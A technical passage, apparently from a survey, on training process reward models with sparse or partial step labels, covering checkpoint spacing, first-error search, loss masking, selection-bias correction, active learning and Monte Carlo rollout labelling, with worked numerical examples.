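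All these figures are lower limits. Emadi's proof shows only that gaps longer than the horizon are too long, though he also states the converse, that gaps within it are short enough to judge every step. Random mistakes by the inspector shorten the permitted gap further. If a checkpoint gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, at most 64% of the divergence gets through, the same loss as two steps at $\eta=0.8$. The 200-step example then needs six checkpoints instead of five.

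Longer sequences need almost proportionally more checkpoints. Emadi proves that the number of checkpoints must grow at least as fast as $H/\log H$ if the number of sequences is to grow only polynomially with length $H$. With $H^2$ sequences, and $\eta$ and $\Delta^2$ as before, a 200-step task needs 4 checkpoints, a 2,000-step task needs 33 and a 20,000-step task needs 246. The number of checkpoints rises about eightfold with each tenfold increase in length, even though the amount of data grows a hundredfold.

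Emadi compared four schedules in a simulation with 20 steps, $\eta=0.9$ and three checkpoints.

| Schedule | Checkpoints | Longest gap | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5, 10, 15 | 5 | 0.41 |
| Random | 2, 13, 14 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Early | 2, 4, 6 | 14 | 0.77 |
| Late | 14, 16, 18 | 14 | 0.77 |

He reports that uniform spacing reduces the worst-case error by 40% to 47%. However, every error in the table equals $1-0.9^L$ to two decimals, where $L$ is the longest gap. The simulation therefore illustrates the formula but adds no independent evidence for it.

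### When some steps lose more signal than others

If the signal decays faster in some parts of the sequence, counting steps is misleading. Emadi measures length by information loss instead. A step with contraction coefficient $\eta_t$ has length $\ln(1/\eta_t)$, and the total length between two checkpoints must not exceed

$$\Gamma = \ln(n\Delta^2) - 2\ln(1-\epsilon).$$

A greedy rule then gives the fewest checkpoints. It works from the start of the sequence and places each checkpoint as late as the limit allows. No other valid schedule can get further with the same number of checkpoints, so none can reach the end with fewer.

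His example is a customer's journey through 50 contacts with a company. The first 11 steps lose a lot of signal ($\eta_t=0.6$), and the rest lose little ($\eta_t=0.95$). With 1,000 customers and $\Delta^2=0.3$, the limit is 5.91. The first 11 steps use up 5.62 of it, and five more bring the total to 5.88, so the checkpoint goes at step 16. The remaining 34 steps add up to 1.7, so a second checkpoint is unnecessary. With a single checkpoint at the midpoint, step 25, the total before it would exceed the limit.

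The greedy rule minimises the number of checkpoints for a given amount of data. If the number of checkpoints is fixed, a balanced placement needs less data. Moving the checkpoint from step 16 to step 7 makes the information loss roughly equal on either side of it and lowers the minimum number of customers from about 960 to about 154. Both calculations require an estimate of $\eta_t$ for each part of the sequence. Nobody seems to have measured this for a language model's reasoning, so equal spacing is a sensible default.

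### One rule at many positions

These bounds treat each step separately. The two hypotheses that Emadi compares differ at only one step, so the only evidence about step 5 comes from what happens after it. A learner that applies the same rule at every position can also use labels at other steps. If it learns from a label at step 49 that 3+5=9 is false, it can reject the same line at step 5, however far away the next checkpoint is.

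Joshi and colleagues call this property time-invariance. A Transformer has it because it uses the same weights at every position. Time-invariance makes every labelled step a training example for the same rule. Without it, longer sequences need proportionally more data, even with complete chains.

In worst-case bounds, a hundred labels on a hundred different sequences are worth about as much as a hundred on one sequence, even if they are all local labels. Suppose a checker should judge all $T$ steps of a new solution correctly with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. An average error per step of at most $\varepsilon/T$ is enough, since the chance of any mistake is at most the sum of the chances at each step. If the judging rule has VC dimension $d$, learning it this well takes about $dT/\varepsilon$ labels, ignoring logarithms, and these can come from random positions, one per sequence.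 The theorems on complete chains of intermediate targets require about $d/\varepsilon$ chains, which also contain about $dT/\varepsilon$ steps.

This argument holds only if the labelled positions are a random sample. If people label only the first ten steps, where a solution usually sets up its equations, the checker isn't trained on the algebra that follows. The horizon still matters for decisions that don't recur, such as how to interpret the question or which strategy to try. These tend to come at the start, far from the outcome, and labels on later calculations provide little information about them. These early decisions are therefore a good place to use scarce human labels.

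In an experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, a single labelled token per solution was enough to improve a model. They studied on-policy distillation, where a student model writes a solution and a teacher model scores every token. The score is

$$r_t = \log \pi^{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1}) - \log \pi^{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1}),$$

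which is positive if the teacher considers the token more likely than the student does. Training usually uses all these scores. Liu and colleagues discarded all but one or two per solution, keeping as few as 0.05% of the tokens.

In mathematics tests on nine student-teacher pairs from the Qwen3 family, training on one randomly chosen token per solution improved the student in every pair. Training on one or two tokens with extreme scores matched training on every token, and in most cases did better. Each score is a judgement of one token, so it doesn't show whether earlier tokens were right. The improvement probably comes from the shared weights, because changing them for one token affects the model's behaviour everywhere.

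More labels weren't always better in these experiments. As Liu and colleagues removed tokens, performance fell, then recovered when only one or two were left. In some of the best runs, the student's predictions moved further from the teacher's overall, so imitation can't explain all of the gain. The student may already have had much of the ability.

The results with random tokens are the relevant ones for a project that pays people to label steps, because the teacher has to score every token to find the most extreme one, so choosing that token saves no labelling. The experiment measured how often the student solved problems and did not test whether a checker trained on so few labels could find mistakes.

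### Stopping at the first error

An annotator who has to read the solution anyway can start at the top and stop at the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues note that without an answer key, this takes about as much work as judging the solution as a whole, because deciding whether it is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake. In the 20-step example with a 5% error rate, the annotator reads 12.8 steps on average, and finding the first mistake, or finding none, determines all 20 prefix labels.

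Gadetsky and colleagues describe PRM training with such data as predicting one position out of $T+1$, where the last means "no error". If a PRM gives three steps the scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the probability that the first error is at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 65%. The probability is 10% for step 1, 9% for step 2 and 16% for no error. Training raises the probability of the position the annotator marked.

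The drawback is that late steps rarely get a label. With a 5% error rate per step, annotators reach step 20 in 38% of solutions, but they would reach step 150 of a longer solution in about one in 2,100. Checkpoints with strict prefix labels have the same problem. Most sequences already contain an error before step 150, so their next checkpoint is labeled "wrong" whatever step 150 contains. Emadi's formulas don't show this because they use the same $\Delta^2$ for every step. Learning about late steps requires local labels after the first error or a way to continue from a correct prefix. The ToolComp annotators did the latter by correcting the faulty step.

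### Searching for the first error

If checking a prefix takes the same effort at any point, binary search is a faster way to find the first error than checking the steps in order. A solution with 15 steps has 16 possibilities: the first error is at one of the 15 steps, or there is none. Labeling the prefix that ends at step 8 splits these in half. If the label is "wrong", the first error is at one of steps 1 to 8. If it is "right", the first error is at one of steps 9 to 15 or doesn't exist. Each further label halves the remaining possibilities, from 8 to 4, 2 and 1, so four labels are enough.

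Suppose the first error is at step 11. The search checks step 8 (right), step 12 (wrong), step 10 (right) and step 11 (wrong). For a sequence of $T$ steps, it takes $\lceil\log_2(T+1)\rceil$ labels, which is 10 for a thousand steps and 15 for 20,000. Both are far below the 246 checkpoints in the earlier calculation. The two results don't conflict, because Emadi fixes the positions in advance and uses the same ones for every sequence, whereas the search chooses each position after seeing the previous label.

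This search doesn't save a human annotator any reading. To label step 8 and then step 12, the annotator has to read 12 steps, one more than if they had started at the top and stopped at step 11. The search saves work when the labels come from rollouts, as in Math-Shepherd. With eight rollouts per step, labelling all 15 steps takes 120 rollouts, while the search takes 32.

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) uses binary search to find the error in about 553,000 solutions with wrong answers. If any rollout from the middle step reaches the right answer, the search continues in the second half; otherwise, it continues in the first half. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) improves the starting point by basing it on how difficult the question is for the model. In its example, finding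 an error at the third step takes three checks if the search starts at the fifth step, but only two if it starts at the third.

The search relies on the labels being "right" up to some point and "wrong" from there on. Local labels may not follow this pattern. In the solution 9, 18, 12, the first step is wrong but the middle step is locally right, so a search with local labels moves on to the last step and reports it as the first error.

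Repairs can break the pattern too. Suppose a 15-step solution goes wrong at step 5 and the model corrects itself at step 8. If the labels count a repaired solution as valid again, the search checks steps 8, 12, 14 and 15, finds each labeled "right", and reports no error. Strict prefix labels avoid this because they stay "wrong" after a repair, but the labeler then has to read the earlier steps to assign them.

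Rollouts have this problem even when the written solution contains no repair, since a continuation may correct the mistake. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) finds that rollouts overestimate faulty steps for this reason. Overestimating them sends the search too late in the solution. On a very hard problem, every rollout may fail even from a correct step, which sends the search too early.

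One wrong label sends the search into the wrong half, and it never goes back. If each label is correct 90% of the time, all four are correct only 66% of the time. Labelling every step takes more work but reveals some mistakes, because a "wrong" followed by a "right" can't occur in a valid series of strict prefix labels.

### Complete or partial labels at equal cost

With money for a fixed number of labels, a project can label a few sequences completely or many sequences partially. Ning, He and colleagues (2019), in *Partial Or Complete, That Is The Question*, compared these options for structured outputs, where a model has to predict several connected labels at once. They measure the information in $k$ labels by how many complete answers they rule out:

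$$I_k = \log_2 |C| - \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 f(a_k)\big].$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of valid complete answers, and $f(a_k)$ is the number still possible after $k$ labels. If the labels constrain one another, each new label in the same structure adds less than the one before.

For example, suppose the task is to assign four workers to ten jobs, with at most one worker per job. The first label identifies one of ten jobs and is worth 3.32 bits. The next three are worth 3.17, 3.00 and 2.81 bits, because fewer jobs remain. Together the four labels contain 12.3 bits, while one label on each of four separate problems gives 13.3 bits, or 8% more. The difference is larger for rankings. Comparing all 45 pairs among ten items gives 21.8 bits, but one comparison from each of 45 separate rankings gives 45 bits.

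By the same measure, prefix labels provide more information when they are spread across solutions. If the first error in a 15-step solution is equally likely to be at any of the 15 steps or not to occur at all, the solution's 15 prefix labels contain four bits in total. One prefix label at the middle step of each of 15 such solutions gives 15 bits. Local labels that don't depend on one another each add the same amount wherever they go, so spreading them across solutions doesn't help.

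Ning and colleagues tested partial labelling on three language tasks:

| Task | Constraint on the labels | Complete data at the start | Data to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events in a text | The order must be consistent | 35 documents | 147 documents |
| Roles of the phrases around a verb | No role occurs twice | 100 sentences | 600 sentences |
| Dividing sentences into phrases | Some tags can't follow others | 2,000 tokens | 14,000 tokens |

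The experiments used existing datasets with complete labels, some of which were deleted to simulate budgets from 10% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. In one condition, the remaining labels covered some structures completely and left the others empty. In the other, they covered part of every structure. In both conditions, a model trained on the complete starting data filled in the missing labels, subject to the constraints and to any labels already present. It then trained on the result and repeated the process.

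Partial labelling gave better average results over 50 runs on all three tasks at every budget below 100%. Ning and colleagues describe the improvement as statistically significant but small. It was greatest at intermediate budgets, because with very few labels the model filled the gaps badly. The gain was largest for ordering events, where the constraints are strongest, and smallest for dividing sentences into phrases, which matches the theory. For verbs with more than six phrases, where each label rules out more options, the gain was much larger than for verbs in general.

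The comparison assumes that every label is correct and takes the same effort. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may have to understand the whole structure even to label part of it. This is a serious limitation for mathematical solutions, where judging step 15 usually requires reading the first 14. If reading takes most of the time, an annotator who has understood a solution should label all of it, or at least every step up to the first error.

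*Grana* (2026), a study of reward models for robots, measured how long twelve annotators took to partially label 100 recordings. Giving numerical progress scores at chosen points took 2.6 minutes per minute of video, while marking only where each subtask ended took 1.1 minutes. Reviewers accepted 76% of the progress scores and 96% of the subtask boundaries without changes. But the boundaries don't show failures within an unfinished subtask. When annotators also marked the quality of the robot's actions, the time rose to 1.5 minutes and acceptance fell to 90%.

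Recent experiments with language models more often vary the number of solutions than the share of labelled steps within each one. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), for instance, selects whole solutions using statistics from existing rollouts. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, a PRM trained on one solution to each of 100,000 problems reached an F1 score of 0.673 on ProcessBench, compared with 0.575 for a PRM trained on PRM800K, which has many solutions per problem. This suggests that labels may be more useful when spread across problems, but the two datasets also contain different kinds of problems. No published experiment appears to vary only the share of steps that humans label in mathematical solutions.

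## Training on only the labelled examples

Most steps in a partly labelled dataset have no label, wherever a project places its labels. The project must choose how the training loss handles the unlabelled steps, and the labelled steps are rarely a random sample of all steps.

### How missing labels enter the loss

The usual method is a mask. Let $m_{i,t}$ be 1 if step $t$ of solution $i$ has a label and 0 if it doesn't. With labels $y_{i,t}$ and scores $r_{i,t}$ as before, the loss is

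$$\mathcal L_{\text{step}} = -\frac{1}{\sum_{i,t} m_{i,t}}\sum_{i,t} m_{i,t}\big[\,y_{i,t}\log r_{i,t} + (1-y_{i,t})\log(1-r_{i,t})\,\big].$$

An unlabelled step adds nothing to this sum, so training does not directly adjust its score. The step's text is still part of the model's input for later steps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the usual code, which gives the value −100 to every position that the loss should skip. A PRM needs this mask even for fully labelled solutions, since only the last token of each step has a label. If a solution has three steps of ten tokens each and an annotator labelled only one step, 29 of the 30 positions have the value −100.

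The denominator determines how much each solution counts. Gan and colleagues divide by the total number of labels, as above, so every label has the same weight and a solution with 20 labels counts ten times as much as one with two. The formula in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* divides each solution's loss by its number of steps and then averages over solutions, so long and short solutions count equally.

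This choice matters when annotators stop at the first error. Suppose solutions have 20 steps, with a 5% chance of an error at each step. If every label counts equally, 5% of the weight falls on wrong steps. If the loss divides each solution by its number of labels, the share rises to 14.7%, because errors in solutions that fail early get more weight. An error at step 2, for example, gets half its solution's weight. The distortion is greatest at step 1, where an error gets all of it. A model that had only the step number to go by would learn a 30% risk of error there, instead of the true 5%. Dividing by the full length of the solution, including its unlabelled steps, avoids the problem here.

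Solutions without step labels can contribute through a second loss, $\mathcal L_{\text{out}}$, which compares the score at the last step with the outcome label. The total loss is $\mathcal L_{\text{step}} + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{out}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the balance. Gan and colleagues use $\lambda = 1$ and average each loss over its own labels. In a batch with ten step labels and three outcome labels, each step label then has a weight of 1/10 and each outcome label has a weight of 1/3. Averaging all 13 labels together would give the step labels 77% of the total weight instead of half.

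### Three ways to treat unlabelled solutions

The simplest choice is to drop every solution that has no step labels. Gan and colleagues compared this with keeping those solutions for the outcome loss. Their step labels came from a random fifth of PRM800K, and their outcome labels came from a second set of mathematical solutions. They tested best-of-N selection, ProcessBench and beam search, which uses the PRM to score unfinished solutions. In their beam search, the policy extends each of four partial solutions in eight ways, and the search keeps the four of these 32 that the PRM scores highest.

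| Labels used in training | Best-of-N | Beam search | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Outcome labels only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 |
| Both | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 |
| Both, but the outcome loss can't change earlier steps | 73.9 | 65.5 | 61.8 |

Dropping the outcome-labelled solutions made every result worse. A model trained on outcome labels alone chose between finished solutions almost as well as one trained on both kinds of label, but it was nearly ten points worse at finding the first error. The model trained on both kinds had about four times as many training solutions as the one trained on step labels alone, so some of its lead may come from the extra data. However, outcome-labelled solutions are cheap, so a project would save little by dropping them.

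The last row of the table shows that outcome labels can also help with earlier steps. Gan and colleagues' model estimates the probability that each step breaks a valid solution and the probability that it repairs an invalid one. Suppose there are no repairs and three steps have break probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The final solution is then valid with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 65%. If the outcome label is "wrong", training raises all three break probabilities. The gradient for each is proportional to its current value, so the middle step's gradient is twice as large as each of the others. The outcome label doesn't show which step broke the solution, so what the model has learned from step labels determines which step gets the largest update.

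Uesato and colleagues also used their outcome-labelled solutions, but they trained the ORM on those first and then trained it further on the step labels to produce the PRM. This was possible because both models predict "correct" or "incorrect" after each step. With so few step labels, they cut the learning rate by a factor of 20 and kept the version with the lowest validation loss from the first 2,000 training steps. Because the PRM started as a copy of the ORM and changed slowly, it probably kept much of the ORM's behaviour, which may be one reason the two models chose answers almost equally well.

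A third choice is to label every unlabelled step "correct". If 95% of steps are correct, few of these labels are false, but all the false ones fall on wrong steps. Suppose annotators check a random 10% of steps. The step 3+5=9 is then labelled "correct" 90% of the time, even though it is always wrong, and a model that fits these data perfectly gives it a 90% chance of being correct.

If a kind of step is wrong with probability $q$ and annotators check a share $c$ of all steps, the model learns a risk of $cq$. Collecting more data in the same way only makes the estimate of $cq$ more precise. At $c=0.1$, the learned risk never exceeds 10%, so a PRM with the usual 50% rejection threshold would accept every step.

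Checking steps at random would at least preserve their ranking. If annotators stop at the first error, the ranking is lost too, because every later step counts as correct. In the solution 9, 18, 12, the training data would then include 18−4=12 as an example of correct arithmetic.

Some methods make a narrower assumption. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) marks all steps as correct only in solutions that reach the right answer. At the trace error rates in ProcessBench, 3.5% of such solutions to grade-school problems would contain a false label, and 51.8% on the worst of the olympiad sets. *FreePRM* (2025) and *TrajSelector* (2025) copy the outcome, right or wrong, to every step and add a third class called "buffer" for doubtful cases. If the copied label is "wrong", FreePRM requires only that the probabilities of "wrong"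 and "buffer" sum to one, so the model can put a step that looks sound in "buffer" instead.

### Why a label is missing

Masking avoids these false labels, but the model then learns only from the labelled steps, so what it learns depends on why the other steps have no label. If a project chooses which solutions to label at random, the labelled steps have the same mix of errors as the others, and the smaller sample only makes the estimates less precise.

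More often, the chance of a label depends on something in the PRM's input. Suppose a project labels geometry problems twice as often as algebra problems. Within each subject, labelled and unlabelled steps are wrong equally often. The PRM's input includes the problem, so it can learn the right chance of error for each subject, even though geometry is over-represented.

However, the PRM's input must include whatever the selection depended on. When it scores step 3, its input contains the problem and the first three steps, but not the final answer. Lightman and colleagues knew every solution's final answer and mostly chose solutions whose answers were wrong. Among steps that look alike given the PRM's input, incorrect ones lead to wrong final answers more often, so this selection puts too many incorrect steps in the training data.

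Missing labels are hardest to handle when a step's chance of being labelled depends on what its label would have been. Annotators may skip steps they can't judge, and those steps are probably wrong more often than average. Lightman and colleagues discarded step labels when the annotator couldn't complete the task. Uesato and colleagues removed about 20% of their data, either because the annotator often disagreed with others or because annotators had flagged the problem as ambiguous. Such filters make the remaining labels more reliable, but they may also remove the most difficult steps, and we can't tell from the remaining labels how many of the removed steps were wrong.

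### How selection distorts the learned risk

Suppose 5% of all steps are wrong, but 30% of the labelled ones are, because the project went looking for mistakes. Suppose also that each class otherwise looks the same, so that the labelled wrong steps are typical wrong steps and the labelled right steps are typical right ones. For a step with features $x$, Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid x,\ \text{labelled})}{P(\text{right}\mid x,\ \text{labelled})} \;=\; \frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid x)}{P(\text{right}\mid x)} \times \frac{0.30/0.70}{0.05/0.95}.$$

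The last factor is 0.429 divided by 0.0526, or about 8.1, so a PRM that fits the labelled data perfectly overstates the odds of an error at every step by that factor. For example, a true risk of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 8.1 gives odds of 0.905, which is a risk of about 48%.

| True risk of error | Risk the PRM reports |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7.6% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 48% |
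| 30% | 78% |
| 50% | 89% |

The ranking of the steps by risk stays the same, so the PRM can still be used to find the most doubtful step in a solution. But uses that depend on the exact scores give wrong results. With a threshold of 50%, the PRM rejects every step with a true risk above 10.9%. For a 20-step solution with a 1% risk at each step, the product of the step scores falls from 82% to 21%.

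One correction is to weight each label by its class's share of all steps divided by the class's share of labelled steps. Wrong steps get a weight of 0.05/0.30, or 0.17, and right steps get 0.95/0.70, or 1.36, so errors make up 5% of the weighted data. The other correction leaves training unchanged and divides the reported odds of an error by 8.1 afterwards. Both require the true error rate of 5%, which must be estimated from a random sample because the labelled steps were selected. About 475 randomly drawn steps give an estimate with a standard error of one percentage point.

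If a project selects solutions by a score, each one needs its own weight, roughly one divided by its chance of selection. This isn't quite right when the project picks one solution after another, because each pick leaves the pool and changes the chances of the rest. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights that allow for this:

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right).$$

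$N$ is the number of solutions in the pool, $M$ is the number the project will label, and $q_m$ is the probability with which it chose the $m$-th one. If every remaining solution is equally likely to be chosen next, $q_m$ is $1/(N-m+1)$ and the weight is 1. If a project labels 100 solutions out of 1,000, the weight on its first pick is 0.19 if that solution was ten times as likely to be chosen as in a uniform random draw, and 1.9 if it was half as likely.

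### When reweighting fails

No weight can correct for a kind of step that nobody labelled. Farquhar and colleagues show that if the selection can never pick certain solutions, those solutions' share of the loss drops out of the estimate. A project that labels only solutions with wrong final answers would never label the solution 9, 18, 12, however many labels it bought. Its PRM might still reject 3+5=9 after seeing similar errors elsewhere, but the project would have no data to test whether it does so in solutions with correct final answers.

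Farquhar and colleagues suggest making a small share of the picks at random, so that every solution has some chance of being labelled. If 10% of the picks are random, no weight is larger than about 10.

Another difficulty with neural networks is that weights can lose their effect during training. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that this happened with class weights in image and text classification. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated part of this work with small networks that told cats from dogs, using weights that ranged from 128 to 1 in favour of one animal to 128 to 1 in favour of the other. By about the 230th pass through the data, all the networks classified half of the test images as dogs. Once a network classifies every training example correctly and with confidence, each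 loss is close to zero, and multiplying it by 128 makes little difference. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, analyse the effect formally.

PRM training may be too short for the weights to lose their effect completely. The 2018 experiments included BERT, a language model that users typically fine-tune for three or four passes over the data. Under extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. Lightman and colleagues trained their PRMs for two passes.

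Removing examples from the over-represented class had a lasting effect in the same experiments, but it wastes labels. To get from 30% errors to 5% in the worked example, a project would have to discard 88% of the labelled mistakes it set out to collect. Correcting the reported odds after training keeps all the labels, but it works only if one factor fits every step, which depends on the assumption that each class otherwise looks the same.

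Farquhar and colleagues found that correcting the bias improved simple models such as linear regression but could be useless or harmful when training neural networks. They argue that actively selected data can counteract overfitting, and that the correction removes this benefit. Their correction weights are still useful for evaluation, because a PRM's average loss on deliberately difficult solutions is higher than its loss on ordinary ones, and weighting can correct the estimate without changing the model.

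### Choosing solutions on purpose

Projects accept selection bias because well-chosen labels can improve a model more than random ones. Choosing examples to label for this reason is called active learning. For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues favoured solutions that had high PRM scores but wrong answers, which they call "convincing wrong-answer solutions". The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in such a solution, so labelling that step is likely to correct it. Labels on a solution with obvious mistakes would mostly match what the PRM already predicts.

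Lightman and colleagues compared selection methods in their small-scale setup, where the large PRM supplies the labels. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem, then used it to score another 1,000 solutions to each problem. For each training set, 80% of the chosen solutions were the wrong-answer solutions that the small PRM scored as most convincing, and the other 20% were the most convincing of the rest, whether their answers were right or wrong. They estimated from the slopes of the fitted lines that this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as uniform sampling.

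The largest training set, with 200 solutions per problem, did slightly worse than the trend predicted. "Let's Verify Step by Step" suggests that selecting a fifth of the pool may have left too little variety among the solutions. The 2.6-fold gain in data efficiency also depends on the labeller, because the large PRM was trained on convincing wrong-answer solutions and may judge them more reliably than human annotators would.

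Lightman and colleagues also tried retraining the small selector as new labels came in. The process was unstable for reasons they couldn't identify, and the resulting PRMs were no better. They had collected most of PRM800K the same way, retraining the large PRM between ten rounds of human labelling, but had no comparison to show whether this helped.

Selecting convincing wrong answers left few correct solutions in the data. In the second phase, which used this selection, 13.2% of solutions ended correctly, compared with 85.1% in a small first phase in which annotators could choose among alternative steps and write their own. Such data still gives a PRM many examples of both correct and incorrect steps, because even a failed solution usually starts with several correct ones, but Lightman and colleagues considered the set problematic for an ORM. If the policy's ordinary solutions were right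 half the time, an ORM trained on the full set would learn odds of success about six times too low. It might also learn that convincing solutions tend to be wrong, which was true of this dataset because of how the team had chosen it. Adding uniformly sampled solutions to the set didn't produce a better ORM than training on uniform samples alone.

*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* instead selects solutions to label by uncertainty, which doesn't require an answer key. Its method, ActPRM, adds several output heads to one language model, each of which scores every step. It selects a solution for labelling if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average score is too uncertain or the heads' scores differ too much. QwQ-32B, a separate reasoning model, labels the selected solutions, and training uses only those.

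On a pool of 100,000 solutions, ActPRM matched the result of labelling every solution (an F1 score of 0.673 on ProcessBench) with half the labelling budget, and scored 3.3 points higher than random selection at that budget. It reached 0.680 with 62.5% of the budget. The researchers chose the two uncertainty thresholds by their results on ProcessBench itself, which favours ActPRM, but most of the other settings they tried also did better than random selection.

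They then applied the trained model to 1,061,763 new solutions. It selected 563,030 of them for labelling, leaving 47% unlabelled, and further training raised the F1 score to 0.750. To check whether the quality of the pool alone explained the improvement, they compared training on 256,000 of the selected solutions with training on 256,000 drawn from the whole pool. The selected solutions gave consistently better results.

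ActPRM selects solutions to label by uncertainty, so it misses mistakes the PRM is confident about, where all its heads make the same error. Lightman and colleagues' method finds many of these by comparing the PRM's score with the answer key, but it misses them in solutions that still reach the correct answer. Labelling some solutions chosen at random would catch some of the mistakes that each method misses.

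*Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) treats every step as correct in solutions that reach the correct answer. In the other solutions, it uses rollouts to check steps, starting with those where the model's uncertainty rises most. When it finds a faulty step, it labels everything before that step correct and everything from there on wrong. The step it finds is the most uncertain error, which may not be the first, so any earlier mistake that the model made with confidence is labelled correct.

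*Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) applies active learning to outcome supervision. It ranks problems by the model's uncertainty, uses the annotation budget to label the most uncertain ones, and discards the least uncertain. Like the PRM studies, it compares this method with choosing problems at random.

### Labels and a changing policy

Even a random sample of labels represents only the policy that generated the solutions. Training changes the policy, which then begins to produce steps that were rare or absent in those solutions, so the same labels cover less of its output.

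Gan and colleagues' results suggest that this matters for PRM800K. Its solutions come from a 2023 version of GPT-4, while the best-of-N tests used six newer policies. The table gives each policy's accuracy on MATH.

| Policy | One random solution | PRM with step labels | PRM with step and outcome labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 70B | 43.6% | 57.2% | 60.7% |
| LLaMA3.3 70B | 69.0% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
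| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.8% | 76.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.2% | 79.9% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3 8B | 51.6% | 46.0% | 59.9% |

For the DeepSeek model, the PRM trained only on step labels chose solutions less accurately than random selection. The DeepSeek model learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) reports that such reasoning often branches, repeats itself and corrects earlier mistakes, unlike the tidy solutions in models' final responses. PRM800K contains hardly any corrections, because most of its annotators stopped at the first error. Adding outcome-labelled solutions raised the accuracy to 59.9%, perhaps because they include other styles of writing. It may also help that the outcome loss directly trains the last step's score, which is used here to choose a solution.

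Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) studied the same problem in reward models that learn from human preferences between whole responses. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they point out that collecting more labels on the first policy's responses may not help. If the reward model can't represent people's judgements exactly, training finds the best approximation for those responses, but a different approximation may be best for a later policy's responses.

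Their remedy is to reweight the old labels. They weight each pair of responses by how likely the current policy is to write it, divided by how likely the first policy was. They retrain the reward model with new weights after every 100,000 training samples. In a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, a larger reward model scored the policy's summaries above the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after two such corrections, compared with 62.9% under standard training.

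The probability ratios for whole responses are so extreme that Ackermann and colleagues had to raise them to the power of 0.001, which turns even a ratio of $2^{50}$ into only 1.035. In a separate run with one random seed, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Changing only the policy that training keeps the model close to, while using the old reward model, gave 67.5%, so most of the gain in that run came without any reweighting.

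The same limits would apply to step labels. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 labelled steps, of which ten check an earlier result, and the trained policy now checks earlier results in 10% of its steps. Reweighting gives each of the ten a weight of 100. The effective sample size, by the standard formula $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, falls to about 925, and the PRM still learns about checking from only ten examples. Labelling 500 random steps from the current policy would add about 50 more examples of checking.

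*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) avoids new labels by repeatedly adapting the reward model to unlabelled responses from the current policy. In its experiments, this sped up training and gave better results under the true reward. Such adaptation can help a reward model detect familiar qualities in new kinds of text, but unlabelled responses can't show whether people would judge a new kind of step differently.

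Relabelling is easy when the labels come from an answer key, but human step labels require paying annotators again for every round. Uesato and colleagues retrained their ORM after each round of reinforcement learning when the policy had started from a few worked examples. When it had started from human-written solutions, they kept the reward model fixed, because retraining had made no significant difference in early tests. They used at most five rounds, so this finding may not apply to policies that change much more.

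A regular audit of randomly sampled steps from the current policy is a cheaper way to find out when relabelling is necessary. A sample of 299 steps has a 95% chance of including at least one example of any kind of step that makes up 1% of the output. If the PRM's average predicted risk of error on the sample is 5% but annotators find errors in 12% of the steps, its labels are out of date or its odds need a new correction. The audit also supplies the true error rate for that correction. The sample has to be random, because solutions chosen to fool the PRM would make any PRM look worse than it is. Lightman and colleagues' retraining was unstable, so it also makes sense to compare each retrained PRM with the old one on the audited steps before using it, and to leave those steps out of its training data.

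## Estimating labels for the steps nobody checked

Human audits cover at most a few hundred steps. If a problem has an answer key, rollouts can supply value labels for its unchecked steps. This is called Monte Carlo labelling, after the general term for estimating a quantity by random sampling.

### From rollouts to a label

To label step 3 of a 20-step solution, a program keeps the problem and the first three steps and deletes the rest. A model called the completer then writes N continuations, each ending in a final answer, and the program compares each answer with the correct one. The fraction that are right is the step's soft label, so if N is eight and five answers are right, the label is 5/8. The program then repeats the process with the first four steps to label step 4.

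If the true chance of success is $p$, the standard error of this fraction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

When a step's true value is $p=1/2$, the standard error of its estimated label is 0.177 with eight rollouts and 0.0625 with 64. With eight rollouts, the label is off by at least 0.25 in 29% of cases.

A 20-step solution has 19 points to sample from, because checking the final answer against the answer key gives the value after the last step. That means 152 rollouts at N=8 and 1,216 at N=64. If each continuation is as long as the part it replaces, the completer writes 1,520 steps at N=8, as much text as 76 full solutions, and 12,160 steps at N=64, as much as 608.

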